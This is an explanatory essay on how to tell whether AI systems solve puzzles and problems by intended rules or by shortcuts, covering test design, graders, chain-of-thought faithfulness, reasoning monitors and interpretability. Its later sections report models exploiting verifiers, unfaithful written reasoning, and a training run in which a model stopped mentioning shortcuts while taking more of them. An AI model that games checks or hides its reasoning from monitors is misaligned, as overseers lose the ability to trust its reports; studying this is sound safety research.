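A solver that guesses between two plausible outputs, such as the cyan line at the top or on the right, passes all n independent test items with probability (1/2)ⁿ. That is 12.5% for the three items in a ConceptARC puzzle, 6.3% for four and 3.1% for five, so a puzzle needs five items to bring the probability below 5%.

Extra attempts weaken the test. Chollet and colleagues explain that the official ARC rules allow two attempts per test grid. If each grid has two plausible outputs, a solver can submit both and pass every time, however many items there are. With four plausible outputs, a solver that guesses twice has a 1/2 chance per item, the same as with one attempt and two plausible outputs.

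A solver that knows the rule but gets 10% of items wrong has only a 59% chance of getting all five right. Ten items with one mistake allowed make a better test, because this solver passes 74% of the time and the guesser about 1%.

These calculations apply only to guesses. New items expose a shortcut only if they break the coincidence it depends on. Varying the kind of question also helps. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five PotARCin tasks and gave it ten new versions of the tasks. It failed at least one version on 15 of the puzzles, usually within the first two versions. However, even 10,000 additional test grids never changed whether one of its programs passed.

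On the same 20 puzzles, asking five different questions once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for asking one question five times. This advantage depends heavily on the task of inventing a new example. Without that task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, which weakens the case for varying the questions.

### Failures with other causes

A system can give different answers to the same puzzle. When Beger and colleagues ran the same ConceptARC puzzles three times, o3 was either always right or always wrong on 81% of the grids, compared with 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. A single failure on a changed puzzle is therefore little evidence of a shortcut unless the tester knows how often the system fails on the unchanged one.

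Misreading is another common cause. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated perception from reasoning in three kinds of visual puzzle: small grid puzzles (Mini-ARC), computer-drawn Bongard problems (Bongard-LOGO), and puzzles about which objects make a board light up (ACRE). A model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so the description could not reveal a rule that connected them. It then solved the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

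| Puzzles | Model | Images alone | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% when given image descriptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 93% from the images alone, so most of the gap between the two models seems to have come from perception.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. That figure probably overstates how much better perception would help, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. A model that misread a grid might have reasoned badly even if it had read the grid correctly. On a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. The descriptions may also have supplied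 some of the abstraction, since the prompts directed the model towards objects, colours and shapes. These are old models, but the study shows how a system can fail a visual puzzle without using a shortcut.

How a grid is presented still matters in newer work. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared nine ways of presenting screens from the ARC-AGI-3 games and graded the results against an answer key. A plain list of cells scored 3 out of 28, while a summary of the objects, their relations and their likely roles scored 25. Easier reading explains only part of this improvement, because the summary includes the objects' likely roles, and working those out is part of understanding the game.

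A wrong answer can help identify its cause, because a shortcut rule produces particular mistakes. If Claude answers 5 instead of 3 for the row 8, 3, 5, and makes the mistakes that its colour-code rule would produce on several other rows, it is probably using that rule. If its wrong answers don't follow that pattern, misreading or carelessness is more likely.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that need no new labels and leave the expensive ones until last.

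1. Run the original test several times to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
2. Withhold the information that the intended rule needs. If a system still scores well above chance, repair the test before using it to judge anyone's rules.
3. Keep the system's rule fixed, if it states one, and make changes that should not matter. These include new names, new colour codes, shifted images, other resolutions and a sweep of each threshold. The correct labels stay the same, so a program can run this step automatically.
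4. Collect other rules that fit the examples, find inputs on which they disagree, and have a person label those inputs.
5. Make small changes that should flip the answer, starting with the features on which the rival rules differ. Use enough items to make a lucky pass unlikely.
6. For each failure, check that the system can read the changed input, and compare its wrong answers with those the suspected shortcut would give.
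7. If the claim is that the system understands a concept in general, write a family of new puzzles about it and try them on people first. ConceptARC took 160 handmade puzzles and more than 400 participants, so this step is worth the cost only for a system that has passed the others.

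## Can a shortcut be caught by reading the stated rule or the reasoning?

Most of these tests need altered puzzles, and some need new labels from people. If a system states its rule or writes out its reasoning, it is cheaper just to read what it wrote. But the text can mislead. Suppose a model solves a train puzzle and writes that eastbound trains have a red car:

- The designer may have meant something else, such as short cars.
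- The model may not apply its own rule, and may label a new train with a red car as westbound.
- The model may have copied the labels from a leaked answer key and only then looked for a rule to fit them.

Anyone who has the designer's solution can check whether the stated rule is the intended one. Checking whether the model applies the stated rule requires testing it on new cases, and checking whether that rule produced the answer requires an experiment on the model.

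### Is the stated rule the intended one?

People who compare stated rules with intended ones usually agree with each other. In the 2026 Bongard study by Langenfeld and colleagues, the two raters agreed on 90 of the 100 rules. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.80. Kappa was 0.70 for the annotators of the ConceptARC rules, who had more categories to choose from.

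A language model can grade rules about as reliably as a person, at least when it has the intended rule to compare them with. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this on *Hero's Journey*, a set of text adventures with hidden rules, by having Qwen3.5-27B score other models' explanations from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right). Two people also scored a sample of 99 explanations. Their agreement was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones. The model's agreement with each of them was 0.84 and 0.79.

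Judging a whole chain of reasoning is harder. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, had one model attempt the 160 ConceptARC puzzles three times each. A second model read only the reasoning and judged whether it showed an understanding of the concept. In 38% of the 480 attempts, this verdict did not match whether the answer was correct. These mismatches include both right answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers despite sound understanding, so 38% is not the rate of shortcuts. When people sorted o3's rules by hand, the comparable figure was 23%, from 99 right grids without the intended rule and 11 wrong grids with it. The two studies used different standards, so the gap doesn't show that the AI judge was too harsh.

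A reasoning error does not always undermine the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 cases in which a model made an error but still reached the right answer. Eight errors were either in side explorations or repaired by the model, seven were in supplementary claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two left the answer without a valid argument. A judge that treated every error as a sign that the model got the answer by luck would have been wrong in most of these cases.

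### Shortcuts on science problems

The largest study of this kind is about problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, define "solution hacking" as reaching the right answer by search, guessing or a similar method in place of the step that the problem was meant to test. A panel of three language models judged the solutions without seeing the official answers, and no model judged its own work. The rate of shortcuts rose with difficulty:

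| Problems | Solutions that used a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2% |
| Competition problems | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 37.4% |

These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. Among right answers on the two harder groups, the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers included as a weak reference. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy.

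Some of these shortcuts are valid methods. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six consecutive primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched when they expected number theory. But a whole number is a product of primes in only one way, so the matching product proves that the answer is right, even though the solution reveals little about the skill the problem was meant to test.

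The panel also made many mistakes. It agreed with experts who held doctorates in the relevant fields on 75.4% of a sample of solutions (a kappa of about 0.45). It missed 40 of the 103 solutions that the experts called shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 that they called clean. Only one expert labelled each solution, so there is no measure of how often two experts would have agreed.

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but the rates are lower bounds only if shortcuts are common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions use a shortcut and the panel makes errors at the same rates as on the experts' sample. It would catch about 61 of the 100 but also flag about 150 of the 900 clean solutions, so it would report more than twice the true number. The low rate on textbook problems shows that false alarms are much rarer there, but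 on hard problems the rates for the best models could be too high.

Forbidding shortcuts gives better evidence that they inflate scores. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to derive their answers properly or say that they could not. With the strictest instruction, the rate of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. That share should have risen if the models had used shortcuts only to save time on problems they could solve properly. The instruction also led them to give up on some problems they could have solved properly, especially in physics.

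Graders could save effort by concentrating on questions where a common mistake gives the right answer. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, gives the example of (−8) − (−5). Some students reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is negative, which correctly gives −3. But the same reasoning also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases in which flawed reasoning led to a right answer. Changing the numbers in those questions would be simpler than training a better grader.

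### Does the system apply the rule it states?

A model can state the right rule without being able to use it. It might recall the rule from its training data, because Bongard's problems have been in print since about 1970 and their solutions are online. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) therefore gave eight models more than one task on the same 100 problems. The models had to solve each problem in the usual way. Separately, they received Bongard's solution and had to say which side each of the twelve images belonged to. They also had to suggest several possible rules, one of which had to be right.

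OpenAI's o1, the best of the eight models, solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts, but it passed both other tasks on only 14 of these. On problem #16, which contrasts clockwise and counterclockwise spirals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o called almost every spiral clockwise. Problem #55 depends on where a small circle lies relative to a cavity in a larger figure, but the models' answers tended to follow whether the circle was on the left or right of the picture, which is also a shortcut.

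However, the sorting task was strict. A model with an independent 10% chance of misreading each image would get all twelve right only 28% of the time. Wüst and colleagues also supplied Bongard's wording for the task, so the results don't directly show whether a model follows the rule it wrote itself.

Recognising the right rule in a list is even weaker evidence than stating it. o1 picked the right rule for 57 problems when it had to choose from all 100 of Bongard's solutions, and for 91 when the list had only ten options, probably because it could eliminate most of the wrong ones.

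These models are now old. In the 2026 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the intended rule and ten labelled images, and it labelled 83.5% of the remaining images correctly. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for memorisation by swapping the two sides of each problem, and the score barely changed (83.8%). But the prompt included the intended rule both times, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model had memorised the solutions.

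Langenfeld and colleagues raise a more general worry: a model's stated rule may be to separate spirals from other shapes, while the model relies on something else when it labels an image. Their solver runs the rule as a program where it can, which removes this doubt, but the program may still not match the rule's wording, for instance if a fitted cut-off mostly determines the labels.

### Stating a rule and acting on it

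*Hero's Journey* tests whether models can act on a rule over several steps. In one task, a warrior must defeat a guardian whose class and role determine which weapon will work. The model isn't told this rule but can infer it from accounts of earlier warriors. It then has to buy a weapon, travel to the castle and fight, and it must start again if it chooses wrongly.

A model could also win by trying every weapon, so Zheng and colleagues multiply the success rate by an efficiency score:

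efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of attempts that trying everything would take and t is the number the model used. If n is 10, success on the first attempt scores 1, success on the second scores 0.44 and success on the tenth scores 0.

Across six models and eight tasks, the models that explained the rule better also tended to act more efficiently. The rank correlation was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For people, the correlation was 0.85, although only seven took part. On tasks where the hidden rule determined which steps to take, the models' correlation was 0.36, which could be due to chance.

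Some models did fairly well with almost no ability to explain the rule. They seem to have done so partly by copying a weapon named in the accounts. If one of the weapons mentioned is right, a model that picks among them at random succeeds half the time when there are two and one time in eight when there are eight. On one of the weapon tasks, the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B rose when the accounts were incomplete and fell when Zheng and colleagues added the rest. Copying would produce this pattern. It is hard to explain if the models were working out the rule, since the extra accounts made the rule easier to find.

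There were also failures in the other direction. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the right item or procedure, its accuracy was higher than its score for acting, by 10 points on weapon tasks and 27 points on procedure tasks. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which penalises a success on the second attempt, but poor play is still not enough to show that a model has the wrong rule.

### Did the stated rule produce the answer?

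A model may apply its stated rule perfectly in every test and still have reached its answer another way. Similarly, it may describe adding numbers by the method taught in school when its network does something different. One way to detect such a mismatch is to change something the reasoning does not mention and see whether the answer changes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers to a question and its reverse. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that places on different continents can't be compared in this way, and wrongly answered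 no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. The questions differed only in the order of the names, which its reasoning never mentioned.

The researchers repeated this with 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
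2. On questions of the same type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The right answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

The rates ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek R1, which also reasons at length before answering, had a rate of 0.37%.

Arcuschin and colleagues have not settled what causes the contradictions. Reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts and actually base its answer on them. They think a hidden bias is more likely, partly because they could detect some of it inside the models before the reasoning began.

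The method detects only contradictions, so a low rate does not prove that the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model assumes that the more famous of two rivers is the longer one, then writes an argument about their lengths. It would give consistent answers in both orders and pass. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a broader range of changes and reports many further cases, including some in which the reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

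Written reasoning can still help reveal shortcuts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's reasoning during programming tasks. This could be far more effective at catching models that exploited their tests than looking only at actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. The monitor can detect a shortcut when the model plans it in writing, so the method works best on shortcuts that take some planning.

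### A penalty on the reasoning

A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut may stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. This happened by accident at Google, in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also fell on the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

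If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any released model, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

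Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to make reasoning faithful. In NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, estimates that the chances of the usual training methods encouraging faithful reasoning are "not very high."

### How early does the answer pass?

If the text can't be trusted, it may still be possible to measure how much the model needed it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, has five steps:

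1. Let the model write its full reasoning for a problem.
2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 20%, 40% and 60% of its length.
3. At each point, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers.
4. Calculate the share of these answers that the verifier accepts, plot it against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
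5. Compare the result with the model's average before training. A higher score suggests a shortcut.

With evenly spaced cuts, the area is roughly the average of the pass rates. In this invented example, one model copies a leaked answer and the other works the answer out:

| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
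| Works it out | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 32% |

Both models reach the right answer and may write equally convincing reasoning. If the average before training was 40%, only the first model would be flagged.

Yu and colleagues also cut reasoning short, but they measured whether the model already favoured its final answer. TRACE measures whether the early answer would pass the verifier, and this difference matters when the verifier accepts more than one answer.

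To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small models on problems with planted loopholes. In one set of mathematics problems, the right answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. In the programming problems, either the prompt contained a solution or the verifier accepted any program with the word "else" in it. The researchers identified the models that relied on leaked answers by replacing those answers with wrong ones and checking whether the models then failed.

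One model's reasoning about arranging seven books on a shelf shows how a leaked answer can distort the working. The model multiplied 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 and wrote 48, which was the right answer to the problem, but the product is 96. An attentive reader could catch this mistake. It is harder to catch a model that reasons normally and then puts a minus sign in front of its answer because the verifier accepts negative numbers. Answers taken early in the reasoning reveal this trick because they are already negative.

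The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the full reasoning. Both had to detect the shortcuts of a single model trained on leaked answers. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. In a more realistic setting, where only a quarter or half of the training problems had a loophole, TRACE also scored above 0.8 on mathematics.

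The scores can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues divided the problems into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the ID numbers, but real loopholes may be less obvious than a number that always matches the answer.

### What the effort measure would misjudge

An early pass is evidence of a shortcut only if an honest solution would have taken longer, and a late pass is reassuring only if the shortcut would have been quick. Several kinds of case break one of these assumptions:

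| Case | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| The answer is easy to guess, as in a multiple-choice question | Early guesses pass, so honest work may look like a shortcut |
| The model keeps writing after it has found the answer | The same false alarm |
| The model already took shortcuts before training | The baseline is too high, so the method misses later shortcuts |
| The shortcut takes as much work as the intended solution | The early answers fail, so the method misses the shortcut |
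| The model writes no reasoning | There is nothing to cut |

Wang and colleagues saw the last case in their smallest programming model, which stopped reasoning once it learned to exploit the verifier. For models that overthink, they suggest measuring the effect on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the baseline.

Shortcuts that take more work may be easier to catch by reading the reasoning. When the researchers disguised a leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, models took longer to learn to exploit it and had to write out the working. A language model that read the reasoning then caught them more often. Reading the reasoning and measuring TRACE scores therefore complement each other, but neither is safe to use as a reward. Wang and colleagues expect that a model trained to keep its TRACE score low would learn to delay its passing answers until the end, just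 as Google's model learned to leave out the incriminating words.

They tested only mathematics and programming, and the method may suit rule-finding puzzles less well. Listing the eastbound trains by name takes little reasoning, so the method might well flag it. But Claude's rule about the second smallest colour code is no easier to find than the intended rule about the middle cell, and o3 sometimes wrote long algorithms where a person would have seen a simple pattern. In such cases, finding the wrong rule takes a lot of reasoning, so the model's early answers would fail just as they would if it were looking for the intended rule.

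## What can a network's internals show about the rule it learned?

When a system writes no reasoning, or its written reasoning reveals little, the remaining option is to examine its internals. This is easy with the Bongard solver, whose rules consist of words such as OUTLINE and FIGURES that its code defines. A neural network has no such vocabulary. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and nobody labels what they represent. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* states that the strategies a model learns this way are inscrutable to its developers.

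A very small network would be readable. Suppose one scores each train as

score = p × (has a red car) + q × (has a short car)

where each bracket is 1 or 0, and calls the train eastbound if the score is above 0.5. If every red car in the examples is short and all the others are long, the weights p = 1 and q = 0 give the right labels, and so do p = 0 and q = 1. Anyone can see from the two weights which rule the network uses. But even a modest modern network has over a hundred million weights, and most of them act on the results of earlier layers instead of on named properties like "red".

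### A tag in the corner of the photograph

Attribution maps avoid the weights and show which parts of an input mattered to a decision. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's score for a class such as "horse" and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs to each layer. Each pixel p ends up with a share Rₚ, and the shares add up to the score:

sum of Rₚ over all pixels = f(image)

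If the train network's weights were both 0.5, a train with a short red car would score 1, and colour and length would each get a share of 0.5.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to two classifiers that recognised horses well in a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and its maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical technique, and some of its maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that the tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

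The map only suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, so the researchers tested this by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse but hardly changed the network's decision. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that the horse was responding to its questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when it could not see a face.

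The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes by borders the researchers had added to the pictures. It accepts only square images, so they had filled in the borders of the others, and on pictures of aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue sky. People who looked through the maps for all 20 classes missed this shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by having a program sort the maps into groups with similar patterns. The sorting also separated the horse pictures into those where the classifier relied on the animal, the tag or the surrounding hurdles.

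### Maps miss what nobody suspects

The tag was easy to recognise once a map pointed to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps also help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut might be. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

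To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the tag, stripes or blur to images that the network had put in other classes. If the network then put more than 85% of them in the class that went with the shortcut, they counted it as relying on the shortcut. For a normal network, that share had to be below 10%.

They then scored how similar each network's maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On this scale, two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The table gives the range of scores across four ways of making maps. All the images had a tag.

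| Images | Networks that rely on the tag | Normal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not a network relied on it, and for dogs the ranges of highlighting in the two cases overlap almost completely. A user who saw a bright tag on such a map could easily reject a sound network.

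A map can reveal a tag only if the user inspects an image that has one. If a fifth of the horse pictures have tags, ten random pictures will all lack one about 11% of the time. If 1% have tags, that will happen about 90% of the time. Sorting the maps of a whole dataset, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, reduces this problem for visible marks. It may not help with a blurred background, which the maps in the 2022 study could not reliably reveal even to someone looking for it.

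Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and nobody had warned the participants, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, including maps. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when people knew about possible shortcuts and had a tool that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "striped pattern".

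*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) disputes that this pessimism should apply so broadly. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on how well it exposes an unknown shortcut, and concludes that some kinds may be effective.

Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the input a network used, not how it used them. In the toy example of stars and moons, a map could highlight the star whether the network recognises its shape or only registers its position.

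### Adding by turning a dial

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reconstruct the calculation a network performs on its inputs. Their most complete success is with a small network that does addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 126 − 113 = 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

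A loop of five numbers is enough to show the method. Each step is a turn of 360°/5 = 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Together they make 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, or two steps. The answer is therefore 2, and indeed 3 + 4 = 7 = 5 + 2. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(72° × (3 + 4 − c)), which is highest when c is right:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
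|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network never has to add 3 and 4 as ordinary numbers. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On a loop of 113 numbers, one dial is not precise enough, because the best wrong answers would score 0.998 and the right one 1. The network therefore uses five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

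Because many formulas can resemble a network's output, Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by changing the network. They broke its output down into waves of different frequencies. Removing the waves at the formula's five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing all the other waves improved it slightly, so those were mostly noise. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas without changing its accuracy.

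The same network had started with a shortcut. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them but still failed on new ones. The dials then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. It rose to nearly 100% only as training removed them, a sudden late improvement known as grokking. The improvement depended on a penalty for large weights, which favoured the dials because they needed less weight than a memorised table. For thousands of passes, someone looking only at test scores would have thought the network had just memorised the pairs, when most of the general method was already there.

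### Strange but general

There are only 12,769 pairs, so the researchers could test the network on every pair it had not seen, and it got nearly all of them right. A reader who saw its use of cosines without the explanation might well mistake it for a shortcut, but by Millière and Rathkopf's standard, which judges a strategy by how far it extends to new cases, the network can do modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes the change as one from rote memorisation to principled understanding.

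Networks can also add correctly by other methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites experiments by Zhong and colleagues in which some transformers used a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles reading a clock face, and others used a less familiar "Pizza" algorithm. A checker that accepted only the Clock would wrongly reject networks that add correctly.

Reconstructing even this tiny network took a lot of manual work. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a rule as it forms. They usually work out the finished mechanism first and then look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network, so the method is more useful for explaining how a known rule arose than for spotting an unknown one during training.

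### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to reconstruct, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trace one answer at a time in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using millions of "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they graph how the active features influence one another and the answer. They check the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

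When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59, it works along several paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- Another finds the last digit. It looks up 6 + 9 in a memorised table and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct sum. The estimate can be off by up to 4 without causing an error. If it were 101, the nearest candidate would be 105, and the model would get the sum wrong.

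The interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph is therefore better at showing that the paths are separate than at predicting exact answers.

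When the model was asked how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced calculation involves no carrying. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a separate process. This is another case of unfaithful written reasoning, although here the answer is right and the described method would also have produced it.

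The model uses parts of its addition method well beyond simple sums, even though a rough estimate plus a memorised table may sound like a shortcut. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model predicts the next entry in a table of costs, or the end time of an astronomical observation. In one citation, the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. This reuse would be unexpected if the model had merely memorised the answers to common sums.

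### Two rules at once

A network can use the intended rule and a different one together, whereas a program in the Bongard solver's language is one or the other. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step through Texas, and swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". But the graph also showed a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the right answer came partly from reasoning and partly from a shortcut that skips working out which state Dallas is in.

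Finding the intended steps in a network does not rule out a shortcut, because the network may also have another route to the answer, and the route that matters may change from one prompt to the next.

The tracing also leaves a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those cover only a fraction of the mechanisms involved. Ameisen and colleagues report that their best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a test set, after they had removed the easiest cases. Their graphs show what information moves from one word to another but not why it moves. This could leave out most of a rule such as "look at the middle cell", which depends on choosing where to look.

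### Planets without gravity

Instead of tracing the calculation, a researcher can teach the network a related task and see what it carries over. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planetary orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems:

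F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. It did so almost perfectly on new systems, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average.)

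They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small new dataset, to predict forces. For the planets of our own solar system, it saw the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different laws, none of them close to Newton's. One was

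F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which contains neither the sun's mass nor the distance. Three of the five laws left out distance altogether, so moving a planet twice as far away would not have changed the force on it.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar labelled cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the data and the search were good enough to find it.

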